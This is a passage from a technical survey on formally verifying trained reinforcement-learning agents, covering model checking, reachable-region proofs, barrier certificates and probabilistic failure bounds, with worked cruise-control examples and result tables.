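Building the chain takes most of the time. Storm built and checked the whole *Crazy Climber* environment in 0.4 seconds without a policy. The chain for the trained policy has the same number of states but took 1,313 seconds to build, because the program had to query the network in each one. Solving the equations took a negligible part of that time.

The table shows large cases from several studies. The computers differed, so the times per state are only a rough guide.

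| Environment | States in the chain | Total time | Time per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, 11×11 grid | 1,771,561 | 4,223 s | 2 ms |
| *James Bond* (simplified Atari game) | 159,744 | 1,997 s | 13 ms |
| *Crazy Climber*, policy as trained | 40,960 | 1,313 s | 32 ms |
| Three bridges | 27,856 | 51 s | 2 ms |
| End of a *Pokémon* battle | 6,720 | 401 s | 60 ms |
| Stock trading by a language model | 691 | 678 s | 1 s |

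The largest chain comes from the 2022 paper, which used a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The agent and two obstacles can each be in any of the 121 cells of an 11×11 grid, which gives 121³ = 1,771,561 states. A 12×12 grid gives 2,985,984 states. COOL-MC built that chain in 6,619 seconds, but Storm failed to check it. An *n*×*n* grid has *n*⁶ states, so doubling its sides multiplies the number of states by 64. More memory would therefore allow only slightly larger grids.

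Fixing the policy can save memory even if the agent reaches nearly every state. Storm ran out of memory on a 10×10 grid environment with 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions. It could check the trained agent's chain, which still has a million states but only 29 million transitions.

The savings are greatest when the agent reaches only a small part of the environment. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extends COOL-MC to several agents that take turns. The state records whose turn it is, and the program queries that agent's network. With every agent's policy fixed, the result is again a Markov chain. For the end of a *Pokémon* battle, the environment has 31.5 million states, too many for Storm to hold in memory, but the two trained agents reach only 6,720 of them. This result covers only their most likely actions. A complete battle was still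 too large for the program to finish within 24 hours.

### Language models as policies

Gross and colleagues tested five small open language models as policies on three tasks and compared them with agents trained by deep Q-learning. In Frozen Lake, four of the language models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for the trained agent.

The fifth model, a version of Mistral, never fell in. It also never reached the goal, since its chain has only four states and the shortest route to the goal passes over seven tiles. In the taxi task, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel, while the trained agent never did.

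All five models were small enough to run on a local computer, so these scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The running times are more informative. A small DeepSeek model that reasons at length before answering took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake and had not finished the stock-trading task after five hours. At one second per query, a chain with a million states would take over 11 days. Queries for different states are independent, so running them in parallel would shorten this.

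*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes a related method for checking the text a language model writes. The method treats each partial text as a state and each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as a transition. Following every token would be impossible, so it follows only the most likely ones, up to a chosen combined probability, and sends the rest to a dead-end state.

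The probability of reaching an undesirable text in this reduced chain is a lower bound, because the discarded continuations might also contain such texts. Adding the discarded probability gives an upper bound. If each step keeps exactly 90% of the probability, the discarded share after five tokens is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. For longer texts, the upper bound soon approaches 1.

Agents that plan and act over many steps are harder still to check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and checking their behaviour, included no study that applies this kind of model checking to their plans. One obstacle is that such an agent usually bases each action on everything that has happened so far.

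## Proving safety for unlimited time in continuous environments

COOL-MC visits states one by one, which is impossible when speeds and distances vary continuously. A proof then has to cover whole regions of states at once. Such a proof is much easier for a single decision than for everything that happens after it.

### Checking a single decision

For the cruise-control agent, a single-decision check (the step-wise kind from the first section) might be whether the network ever accelerates when the gap is below 5 metres.

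Marzari and colleagues describe two ways to check whether any input in the region triggers the forbidden action. Exact solvers search for such an input and return it if there is one. In the worst case, their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Bound-propagation tools work through the network layer by layer and calculate a range that contains every value each neuron can take. This is faster, but the ranges may be too wide to show whether the forbidden action is possible.

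Suppose that, within some region, the network's score for accelerating is *x* and its score for braking is *x* + 1, where *x* lies between 0 and 1.5. Braking always wins. A tool that tracks only the ranges gets 0 to 1.5 for accelerating and 1 to 2.5 for braking, and because these overlap, the result is inconclusive. Splitting the region at *x* = 0.75 solves the problem:

- first half: accelerating 0 to 0.75, braking 1 to 1.75
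- second half: accelerating 0.75 to 1.5, braking 1.75 to 2.5

Braking now clearly wins in both halves. This technique, called branch and bound, may require exponentially many pieces for a difficult network.

In July 2026, Marzari and colleagues compared the running times of such tools. On a standard aircraft collision-avoidance network, many performed about equally well. On policies for tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, bound propagation consistently beat exact solvers as the number of checks grew. The tools α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled particularly well. All these tests checked how sensor noise affects single decisions by fairly simple networks.

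The survey also compares methods that help with debugging by mapping all the inputs for which a network chooses wrongly. On one collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, an approximate method, found 91% of the unsafe region in 13 seconds. RF-ProVe covered about as much in 0.3 seconds by giving up certainty, with an error of 0.06%.

A cruise-control network that brakes whenever the gap is below 5 metres passes the check above, but the car will still crash if it reaches that gap while closing in at 8 metres per second. *Case Study* (2019), which concerns a self-driving racing car, therefore recommends tracing how the car's state changes over time.

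Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for checks over many steps, and they give no comparable ranking of tools for them. They attribute this to the difficulty of modelling the environment, its uncertainty and properties that unfold over time. Anyone choosing a closed-loop verification tool therefore has much less evidence to guide the choice.

One simple way to verify a network's behavior over time is to make a copy of the network for every step and check all the copies together. A network with 128 hidden neurons then becomes one with 128,000 over 1,000 steps. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, doubted that even the best verifiers could handle the 50 or so steps a simulated spacecraft needs to dock. Even when a verifier can handle all the copies, the result covers only a finite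 number of steps.

### Enclosing every reachable state

Bacci and colleagues avoid copying the network by keeping track of a region that contains every state the system could be in. They describe this region as a collection of polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces. Their method works as follows:

1. Enclose all the starting states in polyhedra, and call this region $X_0$.
2. Compute a region $X_{t+1}$ that contains every state that can follow a state in $X_t$, for any disturbance and sensor noise the model allows.
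3. If the new region touches an unsafe state, stop with an inconclusive result.
4. If the new region lies entirely inside the earlier ones, stop with a proof of safety. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

In symbols, the proof succeeds at step *k* if

$$X_k\subseteq X_0\cup\dots\cup X_{k-1}\quad\text{and}\quad (X_0\cup\dots\cup X_k)\cap B=\emptyset,$$

where *B* is the set of unsafe states. The first condition means that every step from the combined region leads back into it, so the region is an invariant. It contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, so the agent is safe for unlimited time. The computer has only examined *k* steps.

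To see how this ends, imagine a simplified agent that sets the gap directly. At each step it shrinks the gap by 1 metre if the gap is above 10 metres, and widens it by 1 metre otherwise. The starting gap is between 12 and 14 metres. The regions are:

- after one step: 11 to 13 metres
- after two steps: 10 to 12 metres
- after three steps: 9 to 11 metres
- after four steps: 9 to 11 metres

The fourth region adds nothing new, so the gap will stay between 9 and 14 metres forever.

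The method can prove that an agent is safe but not that it is unsafe. The regions may include states that the agent can never reach, so a region that touches an unsafe state may be a false alarm. The search may also never end, so Bacci and colleagues limited each run to 300 seconds.

### Computing the next region

To compute the next region, the user first chooses a template, which is a list of directions for the faces of the polyhedra. If one direction is "larger gap", the computer finds the largest gap possible after the next step and places a face there. The opposite direction gives the smallest gap. For each direction δ and each action *a*, it solves

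$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \delta\cdot x'\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x\in X_t,\quad y=g(x)+d,\quad \sigma(y)=a,\\
& x'=f(x,a)+c,
\end{aligned}$$

where *x* is the present state, *x'* the next state, *y* the agent's observation, and *c* and *d* any allowed disturbance and noise. If $X_t$ consists of several polyhedra, each one needs its own calculation.

The condition σ(*y*) = *a* restricts the calculation to states in which the network picks action *a*, so the optimisation problem has to contain the whole network. The networks in these experiments use ReLU neurons, which turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. For a neuron with input *v* and output *z*, Bacci and colleagues add a switch *b* that is either 0 or 1:

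$$0\le z-v\le Mb,\qquad 0\le z\le M(1-b).$$

Here *M* is a number larger than any value the neuron can take. If *b* = 0, the constraints force *z* to equal *v*. If *b* = 1, they force *z* to be zero and allow only inputs that are zero or negative. All the constraints are now linear, apart from the requirement that the switches be whole numbers. The problem is therefore a mixed-integer linear program, for which good commercial solvers exist.

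This encoding represents the network exactly, so any loss of precision comes from the shape of the polyhedra. However, it needs a switch for each neuron, so two layers of 64 neurons need 128 switches, which have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible settings. Solvers rule out most of these without trying them, but much larger networks may be impractical to verify.

When the equations of motion aren't linear, as with a pole balancing on a cart, Bacci and colleagues divide the relevant states into a grid of small boxes and calculate a range of outcomes for each box. This makes the regions slightly larger than necessary but keeps the method sound.

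### Why the template matters in cruise control

The simplest template is a box, which records a separate range for each variable. Suppose the lead car is between 40 and 50 metres along the road and the agent's car is between 0 and 10 metres. The lead car drives at 28 metres per second and the agent's at 36. For simplicity, assume the network accelerates if the gap is above 40 metres and brakes otherwise.

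In one step of 0.1 seconds, the lead car moves 2.8 metres and the agent's car 3.6 metres, so every gap shrinks by 0.8 metres. The table compares the actual gaps with those that boxes allow.

| | Agent braked | Agent accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Speed after the step | 35.9 m/s | 36.1 m/s |
| Actual gap | 29.2 to 39.2 m | 39.2 to 49.2 m |
| Gap according to boxes | 29.2 to 49.2 m | 29.2 to 49.2 m |

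The boxes are wrong because they don't record which agent position goes with which lead-car position. The agent accelerates when it is at 0 metres and the lead car is just beyond 40, and when it is just short of 10 metres and the lead car is at 50. Any box that contains both cases also contains one where the agent is at nearly 10 metres and the lead car is at just over 40. The verifier must allow for the agent having accelerated only 30 metres behind the lead car, although the network would have braked there. In the 2021 experiment, the boxes became so large that they included a gap of zero between the cars.

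An octagon template adds the sums and differences of pairs of variables, including the gap between the two cars' positions. With this template, the regions stayed clear of a crash. But octagons also record where the cars are on the road. After four steps, the lead car is between 51.2 and 61.2 metres along, entirely outside its starting range. The cars never return to an earlier position, so the search produces new regions forever.

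Bacci and colleagues therefore designed a template that records only the gap, the difference in speed, the lead car's speed and the acceleration of the agent's car. In the example, the gaps it gives match the actual gaps in the table exactly. Because the template leaves out the cars' positions, it treats a 12-metre gap the same whether it occurs 1 or 5 kilometres along the road, so the regions can repeat.

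Someone has to find a suitable template for each environment, which takes some understanding of the problem, but Bacci and colleagues could reuse each template for all the agents they trained in that environment. In the thesis, Bacci lists automatic template selection as future work for a related method that handles policies with random actions. Bacci also warns that continuous actions, such as a variable amount of braking, would make errors build up faster.

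### Results on three control problems

Bacci and colleagues tested agents trained with PPO on three tasks. In the first, the agent must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it downwards with a paddle. The ball starts 7 to 10 metres up and loses a tenth of its speed at each bounce. The second task is cruise control, with and without sensor noise of up to 0.05 metres on distance and 0.05 metres per second on speed. The third is cart-pole, in which the pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright. The table shows how many agents they proved safe, with averages for the successful runs.

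| Task | Proved safe | Steps until the regions repeated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball, octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, no noise | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, with noise | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

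The successful proofs establish safety for unlimited time, although cruise-control training episodes ended after 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving. The proofs took under three minutes on average on an ordinary four-core computer.

The failures are harder to interpret because a failed run may mean that the agent is unsafe, that the regions were too large or that 300 seconds was too short. The drop to 5 of 22 therefore does not establish that only a few agents remain safe with noise, as Bacci and colleagues conclude. The verifier also assumes the worst noise at every step. Near the point where the network switches between braking and accelerating, even a small error could lead to either action, which makes the regions grow. Some of the 17 agents without a proof may therefore be safe. Finding out would require looking for an actual crash in the model or running the verifier for longer.

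Bacci and colleagues found no strong correlation between the choice of reward function and safety, so they left the reward out of their results table. One version of the cruise-control reward gave a point for every step without a crash, and another also penalised the agent for straying from a target distance. Before verification, agents with the simpler reward had to average the maximum score of 1,000, meaning that they never crashed in the test episodes. This test could not replace the proof because it covered only the starting states and noise that came up in those episodes.

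Bacci and colleagues also tried a simpler method for unlimited time, called range analysis. They first used the network alone to find the range of gaps and speeds for which each action is possible, then analysed the environment using these ranges instead of the network. The method failed for every agent because it either ran out of time or produced regions that included an unsafe state.

A likely reason is that separate ranges for gap and speed lose the connection between them. Suppose an agent accelerates only if the gap in metres is more than 10 plus four times the closing speed in metres per second. It needs a gap of more than 42 metres at a closing speed of 8, but only more than 10 metres at a closing speed of zero. Range analysis finds only that the agent can accelerate at gaps above 10 metres and at closing speeds up to 8. It therefore has to allow for acceleration at a gap just above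 10 metres and a closing speed of 8, which would cause a crash, even though the agent would not accelerate in that case.

### An unresolved starting region

The 2021 paper gives 30 metres as the smallest starting gap for cruise control, but the agent's car needs 32 metres to brake, so a sound method could not have proved any agent safe for this starting region. Bacci's thesis nevertheless prints the same numbers.

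Other published numbers don't identify the missing region. A worked example in both texts has starting gaps of 20 to 40 metres but gives no speed. At 20 metres, an agent can brake in time only if it is closing in at no more than about 6.3 metres per second. The follow-up paper by Bacci and Parker uses gaps of 3 to 10 metres and speeds of 26 to 32 metres per second. This can't be the missing region, because an agent 3 metres behind and closing in at 4 metres per second needs 8 metres to brake.

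The comparison of templates doesn't depend on the starting region, but the figure of 20 of 22 can't support a claim about any particular starting speed and distance until someone reruns the experiment with known values for both.

### Barrier certificates

Instead of building an invariant step by step, a developer can guess one and check it. A barrier certificate is a function *V* that gives every state a number, with low numbers for safe states. Let $F(x)$ be the state that follows *x* under the finished policy, assuming no disturbances. The certificate proves safety if there are two numbers β < α such that:

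- $V(x)\le\beta$ in every starting state
- $V(x)\ge\alpha$ in every unsafe state
- $V(F(x))\le\beta$ whenever $V(x)\le\beta$.

The third condition means the agent can't leave the region where *V* is at most β, and the second keeps unsafe states out of that region. For the simplified agent that sets the gap directly, let *V* be the absolute difference between the gap and 11.5 metres. All starting gaps have a value of at most 2.5, and a crash has a value of at least 11.5. Any gap with a value of at most 2.5 lies between 9 and 14 metres, and so does the next gap. This range is the same invariant as before, checked in a single step.

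A verifier has to check only one step, however long the agent will run. Tools that verify a single decision can therefore prove safety for unlimited time, if the query includes the certificate and the equations of motion as well as the policy. The hard part is finding a certificate function that meets the conditions everywhere.

Developers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Mandal and colleagues describe a common procedure for a fixed controller:

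1. Train the certificate on a sample of states.
2. Use a solver to search for a state that violates one of the conditions.
3. If there is one, add it to the training data and return to step 1. If the solver proves that there is none, the certificate is valid.

The tool Fossil automates this approach. It leaves the trained policy unchanged, so it counts as verification after training. If the search for a certificate fails, the agent may still be safe, because a different function might have worked.

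Certificates for unsafe states alone can't rule out an agent that does nothing. A Lyapunov certificate proves that the agent makes progress, by requiring *V* to fall with every step until the agent reaches its goal. Mandal and colleagues combine the two types by replacing the third condition with

$$V(x)-V(F(x))\ge\varepsilon\quad\text{whenever } V(x)\le\beta \text{ and } x \text{ is not a goal state}.$$

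If *V* has a lowest value *m*, it can fall by ε at most (β − *m*)/ε times, so the agent must reach the goal within about that many steps. This bound can be very loose. Mandal and colleagues used β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, and set the value of goal states to −10. If −10 is also the lowest value overall, the bound is 110 million steps, whereas most of the networks they simulated docked in 50 to 60.

### The spacecraft results of 2024

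Mandal and colleagues applied this method to a simulated spacecraft that must dock with another while obeying a speed limit that becomes stricter as it gets closer. They first trained networks of different sizes with PPO and ran each 4,000 times. Nearly all learned to dock, but safety varied widely. One network with two layers of 32 neurons docked every time but obeyed the safety rule in only 5% of runs.

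For the proofs, they chose a controller with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate with two layers of 30. Each attempt had a limit of 12 hours. The standard method produced a valid certificate only once, for the smallest starting region, a square reaching 1 metre from the target in each direction. Two changes helped:

- Filtering fixes the certificate's values in goal states and unsafe states by hand, so the network only has to learn the rest. This extended the proofs to squares reaching 3 metres from the target.
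- Composition trains a series of controllers, each with its own certificate. The first brings the spacecraft to the target from nearby. Each later one starts from farther away and only has to reach the region that the previous certificate covers. Five stages covered a square reaching 11 metres from the target, in a little over 5.7 hours.

Whenever the verifier found a violation, Mandal and colleagues retrained the controller along with the certificate, so strictly speaking they did not verify a finished agent. The agent that passed differed from the one PPO had produced, and in the largest case it consisted of five controllers and a rule for switching between them. The result shows that a developer can obtain a verified agent this way, but it is little evidence of how often an agent trained freely would pass unchanged.

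Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) note in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* that exact checks of certificates are hard to scale to deeper networks and systems with many variables. They too train the controller and its certificate together.

### Learning a certificate from rewards

An agent's estimates of future reward can also provide a candidate safety certificate. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) gave an agent a reward of 1 for every safe step and ended the episode at the first unsafe one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state has a value of 100 if the agent can stay safe forever from there, but 9.6 if it must fail on the eleventh step. If failure always comes within a fixed number of steps once it is unavoidable, some threshold value separates the states where the agent can stay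 safe forever from those where it must eventually fail.

This works perfectly only if the estimates are accurate enough. On cart-pole, a standard deep Q-learning agent averaged 493 out of 500, but its estimates met the conditions for a certificate in only 48% of the sampled states. Restricting the estimates to the possible range raised that share to 75%. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a valid certificate. A proof requires the conditions to hold in every state, which sampling cannot establish.

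The conditions used by Tan and colleagues are also weaker because they require only that some action keeps the system safe, not that the trained policy chooses it. Such a certificate can be the basis for a shield, but verifying a policy requires checking the action the policy takes.

### Single-decision checks that cover unlimited time

Checking single decisions can prove lasting safety if the property checked is strong enough. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of an automated drug-delivery system, describes one such method, called VerSAILLE. The user first proves that a set of rules keeps the system safe forever, using a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A network verifier then checks that the policy always follows these rules. Any network that passes has the same safety guarantee, however it was trained. VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated the method on aircraft collision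 avoidance.

In cruise control, the rule can come from the earlier shield example, in which an agent closing in at 4 metres per second needed a gap of more than 17 metres to accelerate for one second. For a closing speed of *w* metres per second, the same calculation lets the agent accelerate only if

$$\text{gap}>w+0.5+\frac{(w+1)^2}{2}.$$

If the agent starts with enough room to brake and always follows the rule, it will always have enough room to brake. The earlier weak check, "brake below 5 metres", fails because it ignores the closing speed.

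The proof assistant shows that following the rules keeps the system safe for unlimited time, and the verifier checks that the network follows them, so neither has to follow the closed loop for thousands of steps. However, someone must find the rules and prove them. The check can also reject a safe agent, for example because the network would accelerate too late in a situation it never reaches.

### Tools for finite horizons

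Most tools for the closed loop still compute reachable regions only for a limited time. *Vancomycert* describes two of them, NNV and Verisig 2.0, as fundamentally limited to finite horizons because approximation errors build up from step to step. The 2021 results show that safety can be proved for unlimited time despite these errors if the regions stop growing before they touch an unsafe state, although two of the three tasks needed a hand-designed template.

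Recent work still concentrates on finite horizons. *Closing the Loop* (September 2026) applies branch and bound to the closed loop and includes a fixed number of steps in its definition of a system. A finite horizon is enough for a task with a natural end, such as docking or parking. But a car may follow another for hours, and a proof for the first few seconds does not cover most of that drive.

Developers of closed-loop tools compare them in an annual friendly competition. Sasaki (2026) reports that the 2026 edition tested four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks. In the benchmarks, neural networks control either continuous systems or hybrid ones, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. They give developers common test problems for neural controllers in general, but don't fill the gap that Marzari and colleagues identified for policies trained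 by reinforcement learning.

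## Bounding the probability of failure in continuous environments

The proofs in the previous section allow every disturbance in a given range, however unlikely, so they are poorly suited to random faults. If a car's brakes fail to respond once in a thousand steps on average, enough of these faults in a row will cause a crash, and no proof can rule that out. The agent may still be safe enough to use, but to find out, a verifier has to calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure.

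### From regions to a finite model

Bacci and Parker published a method for this in 2020, called MOSAIC. It requires a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, a known deterministic environment, and a fault model that gives the probability of each fault. From a single starting state, the agent can reach only finitely many states in *k* steps, so an ordinary Markov chain would be enough. But a range of starting states contains infinitely many of them, so MOSAIC works with regions:

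1. Cover the starting states with boxes.
2. Split each box into parts in which the network always picks the same action.
3. For each part and each possible fault, compute a box that contains every state that could come next, and record the fault's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new boxes until the horizon. If a box touches an unsafe state, count it as a failure and stop there.

The result is a finite Markov decision process whose states are boxes. It has no record of which part of a box the system is in, so the calculation assumes the worst one. Write $\bar F_k(R)$ for the bound on the probability of failure within *k* steps from box *R*. It is 1 if *R* touches an unsafe state and 0 for any other box with no steps left. Otherwise,

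$$\bar F_k(R)=\max_j\ \sum_w p(w\mid a_j)\,\bar F_{k-1}(R_{j,w}),$$

where $a_j$ is the network's action in part *j*, $p(w\mid a_j)$ is the probability that this action has outcome *w*, and $R_{j,w}$ is the box that follows.

Take the simplified agent from the previous section, which shrinks the gap by 1 metre if it is above 10 metres and widens it by 1 metre otherwise. Suppose each action happens twice with probability 0.2, a gap below 8.5 metres is unsafe, and the starting gap is between 9.5 and 11 metres. The network's choice divides this range into two parts:

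- From 9.5 to 10 metres, the agent widens the gap, so the next step carries no risk.
- From 10 to 11 metres, it shrinks the gap to 9–10 metres with probability 0.8 and to 8–9 metres with probability 0.2. The second range includes unsafe gaps, so the risk counts as 0.2.

The bound for one step is therefore 0.2. This is the true risk for a starting gap of 10.2 metres, but it is too high for a gap of 10.8 metres, which cannot fall below 8.8 metres. Splitting the second part at 10.5 metres corrects this, since the upper half then gets a bound of zero.

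The bound is never lower than the true probability of failure. With no steps left, this holds because every box that contains an unsafe state counts as a failure. With *k* steps left, any real state lies in one of the parts, where the network takes the recorded action and each outcome lands inside the recorded box. If the bounds for *k* − 1 steps are not too low, their average for that part is not too low either, and the maximum over all parts is at least as high as that average.

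The bound can easily be too high, though. A box counts as failed even if only a corner of it is unsafe, and boxes include states that the agent can't reach. The calculation can also assume a different part of the box at each step, which may combine pieces of several runs into one that could never happen.

### Results for the pendulum and cart-pole

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on deep Q-learning agents for two balancing tasks, cart-pole and a pendulum. The networks had three layers of 64 neurons, and each action happened twice with probability 0.2. Both tasks used a horizon of seven steps. The pendulum analysis took about 50 minutes and up to 225,000 abstract states, and the cart-pole analysis took about 30 minutes and 75,000 states.

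For the pendulum, part of the starting region had a bound of zero, and 50 rounds of splitting found more safe areas. For cart-pole, Bacci reports in the thesis that most of the starting region had bounds close to zero, with a few outliers up to 0.33. Longer horizons timed out on the pendulum because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of steps. At the standard step lengths, seven steps cover only 0.14 seconds of cart-pole and 0.35 seconds of the pendulum.

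### Policies that choose at random

Bacci and Parker extended the method in 2022 to policies that sample their actions. A fault has the same probability everywhere, but a policy might accelerate with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.2 in a nearby one. Each transition between regions therefore has an interval of probabilities, and the finite model becomes an interval Markov decision process.

To find these intervals, the verifier first computes the range of each network output over the region, using the optimisation method from the previous section. The network converts its outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

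$$p_1=\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}.$$

The first action is most likely when its own output is as high as possible and its rival's is as low as possible. Suppose the first output lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. Then

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{1}}=0.50\ \le\ p_1\ \le\ \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0}}=0.88.$$

The paper's printed formula for the upper bound appears to be wrong, because it uses 1 − *x* instead of *x*, the rival's lowest output. In this example, it uses 1 instead of 0 and gives an upper bound of 0.73, although the real probability could be 0.88. The thesis repeats the formula. The code is public, so anyone who relies on the results can check which version of the formula it uses.

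Even the correct interval may be wider than necessary, because it is computed as if the two outputs varied independently. If the first output is always 1 higher than the second, the true probability is 0.73 throughout the region, but the interval is still 0.50 to 0.88.

The verifier then calculates the worst case over these intervals, just as for an environment model with uncertain probabilities. If accelerating leads to a region with a risk of 0.3 and braking to one with a risk of 0.1, the worst case is 0.88 × 0.3 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.276. The policy's real probabilities always fit the intervals, so the result is still an upper bound. (The proof in the paper instead takes the top of every interval, and those values can add up to more than 1. Using the real probabilities fixes this.)

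Proofs for unlimited time are much harder here. Bacci explains that every action has at least a small probability in every state, so the search is very unlikely to find an invariant.

### Refining the regions

If a region is too large, an action's probability might range from 0 to 1, which is uninformative. Bacci and Parker therefore set a maximum spread φ and split each region until no action's probability varies by more than φ. To choose a split, the program samples 1,000 states in the region and looks for the cut, along the directions in the template, that best separates high probabilities from low ones. Sampling also saves time, because if the sampled probabilities already differ by more than φ, the program can split the region without the slower exact calculation.

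The spread matters because errors multiply over time. Suppose a crash requires accelerating seven times in a row, and the agent accelerates with probability 0.5 each time. The true risk is 0.5⁷, or about 0.008. If the upper end of every interval is higher than the true probability by the full spread, the bounds are:

- φ = 0.1: 0.6⁷ ≈ 0.03
- φ = 0.33: 0.83⁷ ≈ 0.27
- φ = 0.5: 1⁷ = 1

Bacci's thesis incorrectly claims that the uncertainty about the probability of a whole path shrinks to below φ*ᵏ after *k* steps. If each step has a probability between 0.5 and 0.83, a path of two steps has a probability between 0.25 and 0.69. The spread is 0.44, which is larger than the claimed limit of 0.33², or about 0.11.

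### One environment, twelve different bounds

The 2022 experiments used agents trained by PPO in three environments. Each network had two hidden layers, with 32 neurons per layer for the bouncing ball and 64 for cruise control and the pendulum. For cruise control over seven steps, Bacci and Parker varied the shape of the regions, the maximum spread, and whether the program merged a new region into an earlier one that contained it. The table shows the bound on the probability of a crash and the running time in minutes.

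| Shape of regions | Merging, φ = 0.5 | Merging, φ = 0.33 | No merging, φ = 0.5 | No merging, φ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.62 (29) | 0.084 (85) | 0.17 (64) | 0.040 (176) |
| Octagons | 0.12 (30) | 0.078 (60) | 0.12 (52) | 0.031 (152) |
| Custom template | 0.53 (34) | 0.47 (70) | 0.16 (48) | 0.038 (113) |

The highest bound is twenty times the lowest, although only the verifier's settings differ. Someone who saw only the 0.62 might reject an agent they would have accepted at 0.031. If the software computes the intervals correctly, all twelve are valid upper bounds, so the lowest is the one to use. It took about five times as long to compute as the highest.

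Merging makes the model smaller but replaces a region with a larger one, which may include an unsafe state. It worsened the results most with the custom template, which Bacci and Parker had designed to follow the network's decision boundaries. They suspect that this template groups together large areas that eventually overlap with the unsafe states. Without merging, the custom template did almost as well as octagons.

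The bouncing ball shows even more clearly that a high bound can reflect the method rather than the actual risk. With the larger of two starting regions and a horizon of 20 steps, boxes with merging gave a bound of 0.63 in 30 minutes. Octagons with merging gave a bound of zero in 33 minutes, so the true risk was zero.

For the pendulum, which has three actions and more complicated motion, boxes gave a bound of 0.057 over six steps in about 70 minutes. Seven steps exceeded the three-hour limit, as did six steps with octagons. Most horizons in these experiments were the longest the program could handle in three hours.

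### A crash just after the horizon

The low bound for cruise control needs to be interpreted as carefully as the high one. The agent starts 3 to 10 metres behind the lead car, closing in at up to 4 metres per second. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, as in the 2021 paper, the seven-step horizon lasts 0.7 seconds, and even an agent that always accelerates gains at most about 3.1 metres on the lead car in that time. It can therefore crash within the horizon only if it starts at almost the smallest gap and almost the highest speed.

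From the worst starting state, however, even an agent that always brakes will crash, as the previous section showed. It hits the lead car after 0.84 seconds, during the ninth step, so the probability of a crash from this state is at most 0.031 within seven steps but 1 within nine. A developer can catch this kind of problem without analysing the network by checking whether the safest possible actions would prevent a crash after the horizon.

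### Telling a loose bound from an unsafe agent

The methods of 2020 and 2022 produce only upper bounds on the probability of failure. If the result is 0.62, the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.62. A lower bound would narrow this range, and both papers list lower bounds as future work, mainly to guide refinement.

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, compute bounds on both sides, for unlimited time. Their method groups states by the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether *x* + *y* is at most 1. To check whether the risk exceeds a threshold, it does the following:

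1. It starts with a single question, whether the state is unsafe.
2. It builds the abstraction for the trained policy and calculates the worst-case risk. If this is within the threshold, the policy is safe.
3. Otherwise, it collects paths to unsafe states whose total probability exceeds the threshold, and checks whether the real policy can follow enough of them from the same starting state. If so, the policy is unsafe.
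4. If not, it adds questions that rule out the false paths and returns to step 2.

Repeating this for different thresholds tightens the upper and lower bounds on the risk. A failed check in step 3 also shows where the abstraction is too coarse, whereas the 2022 method splits regions wherever the action probabilities vary, even if the variation hardly affects safety.

In experiments, the method found informative bounds. Vinzent and colleagues also wrote the network and its environment in the input languages of leading probabilistic model checkers, but the checkers solved almost none of the problems. COOL-MC avoids this difficulty by querying the network separately. However, the new method requires every variable to be a whole number within a fixed range, so the values in a continuous system would first need to be rounded. The policy must also be deterministic, although its actions can have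 random effects.

Intervals can also represent errors in what an agent sees. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds an interval model for a system that estimates its position from images, then checks how well the model fits a new environment. Its running example is a deep Q-learning agent that drives a car up a hill.

### Certificates for random systems

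The number of regions grows quickly with the horizon. Certificates avoid this problem, as the barrier certificates in the previous section did. For a random system, the certificate's value may rise on some steps but must not rise on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, use a function *V* that is never negative and meets two conditions:

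- $V(s)\ge 1$ in every unsafe state
- $\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s]\le V(s)$ in every other state, where *s'* is the next state under the policy.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from *s* is then at most *V*(*s*), because the expected value of *V* never rises and *V* is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Court and colleagues' risk budget relies on the same argument.

For the always-slow agent in the corridor, set *V* to 0.03 at A, 0.02 at B, 0 at the exit and 1 after a crash. The average value after a step from A is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298, which is below 0.03. From B it is 0.01, which is below 0.02. This proves that the crash probability is at most 0.03, without calculating the exact value of 0.0199. A poorly chosen certificate gives a looser bound, just as a coarse abstraction does.

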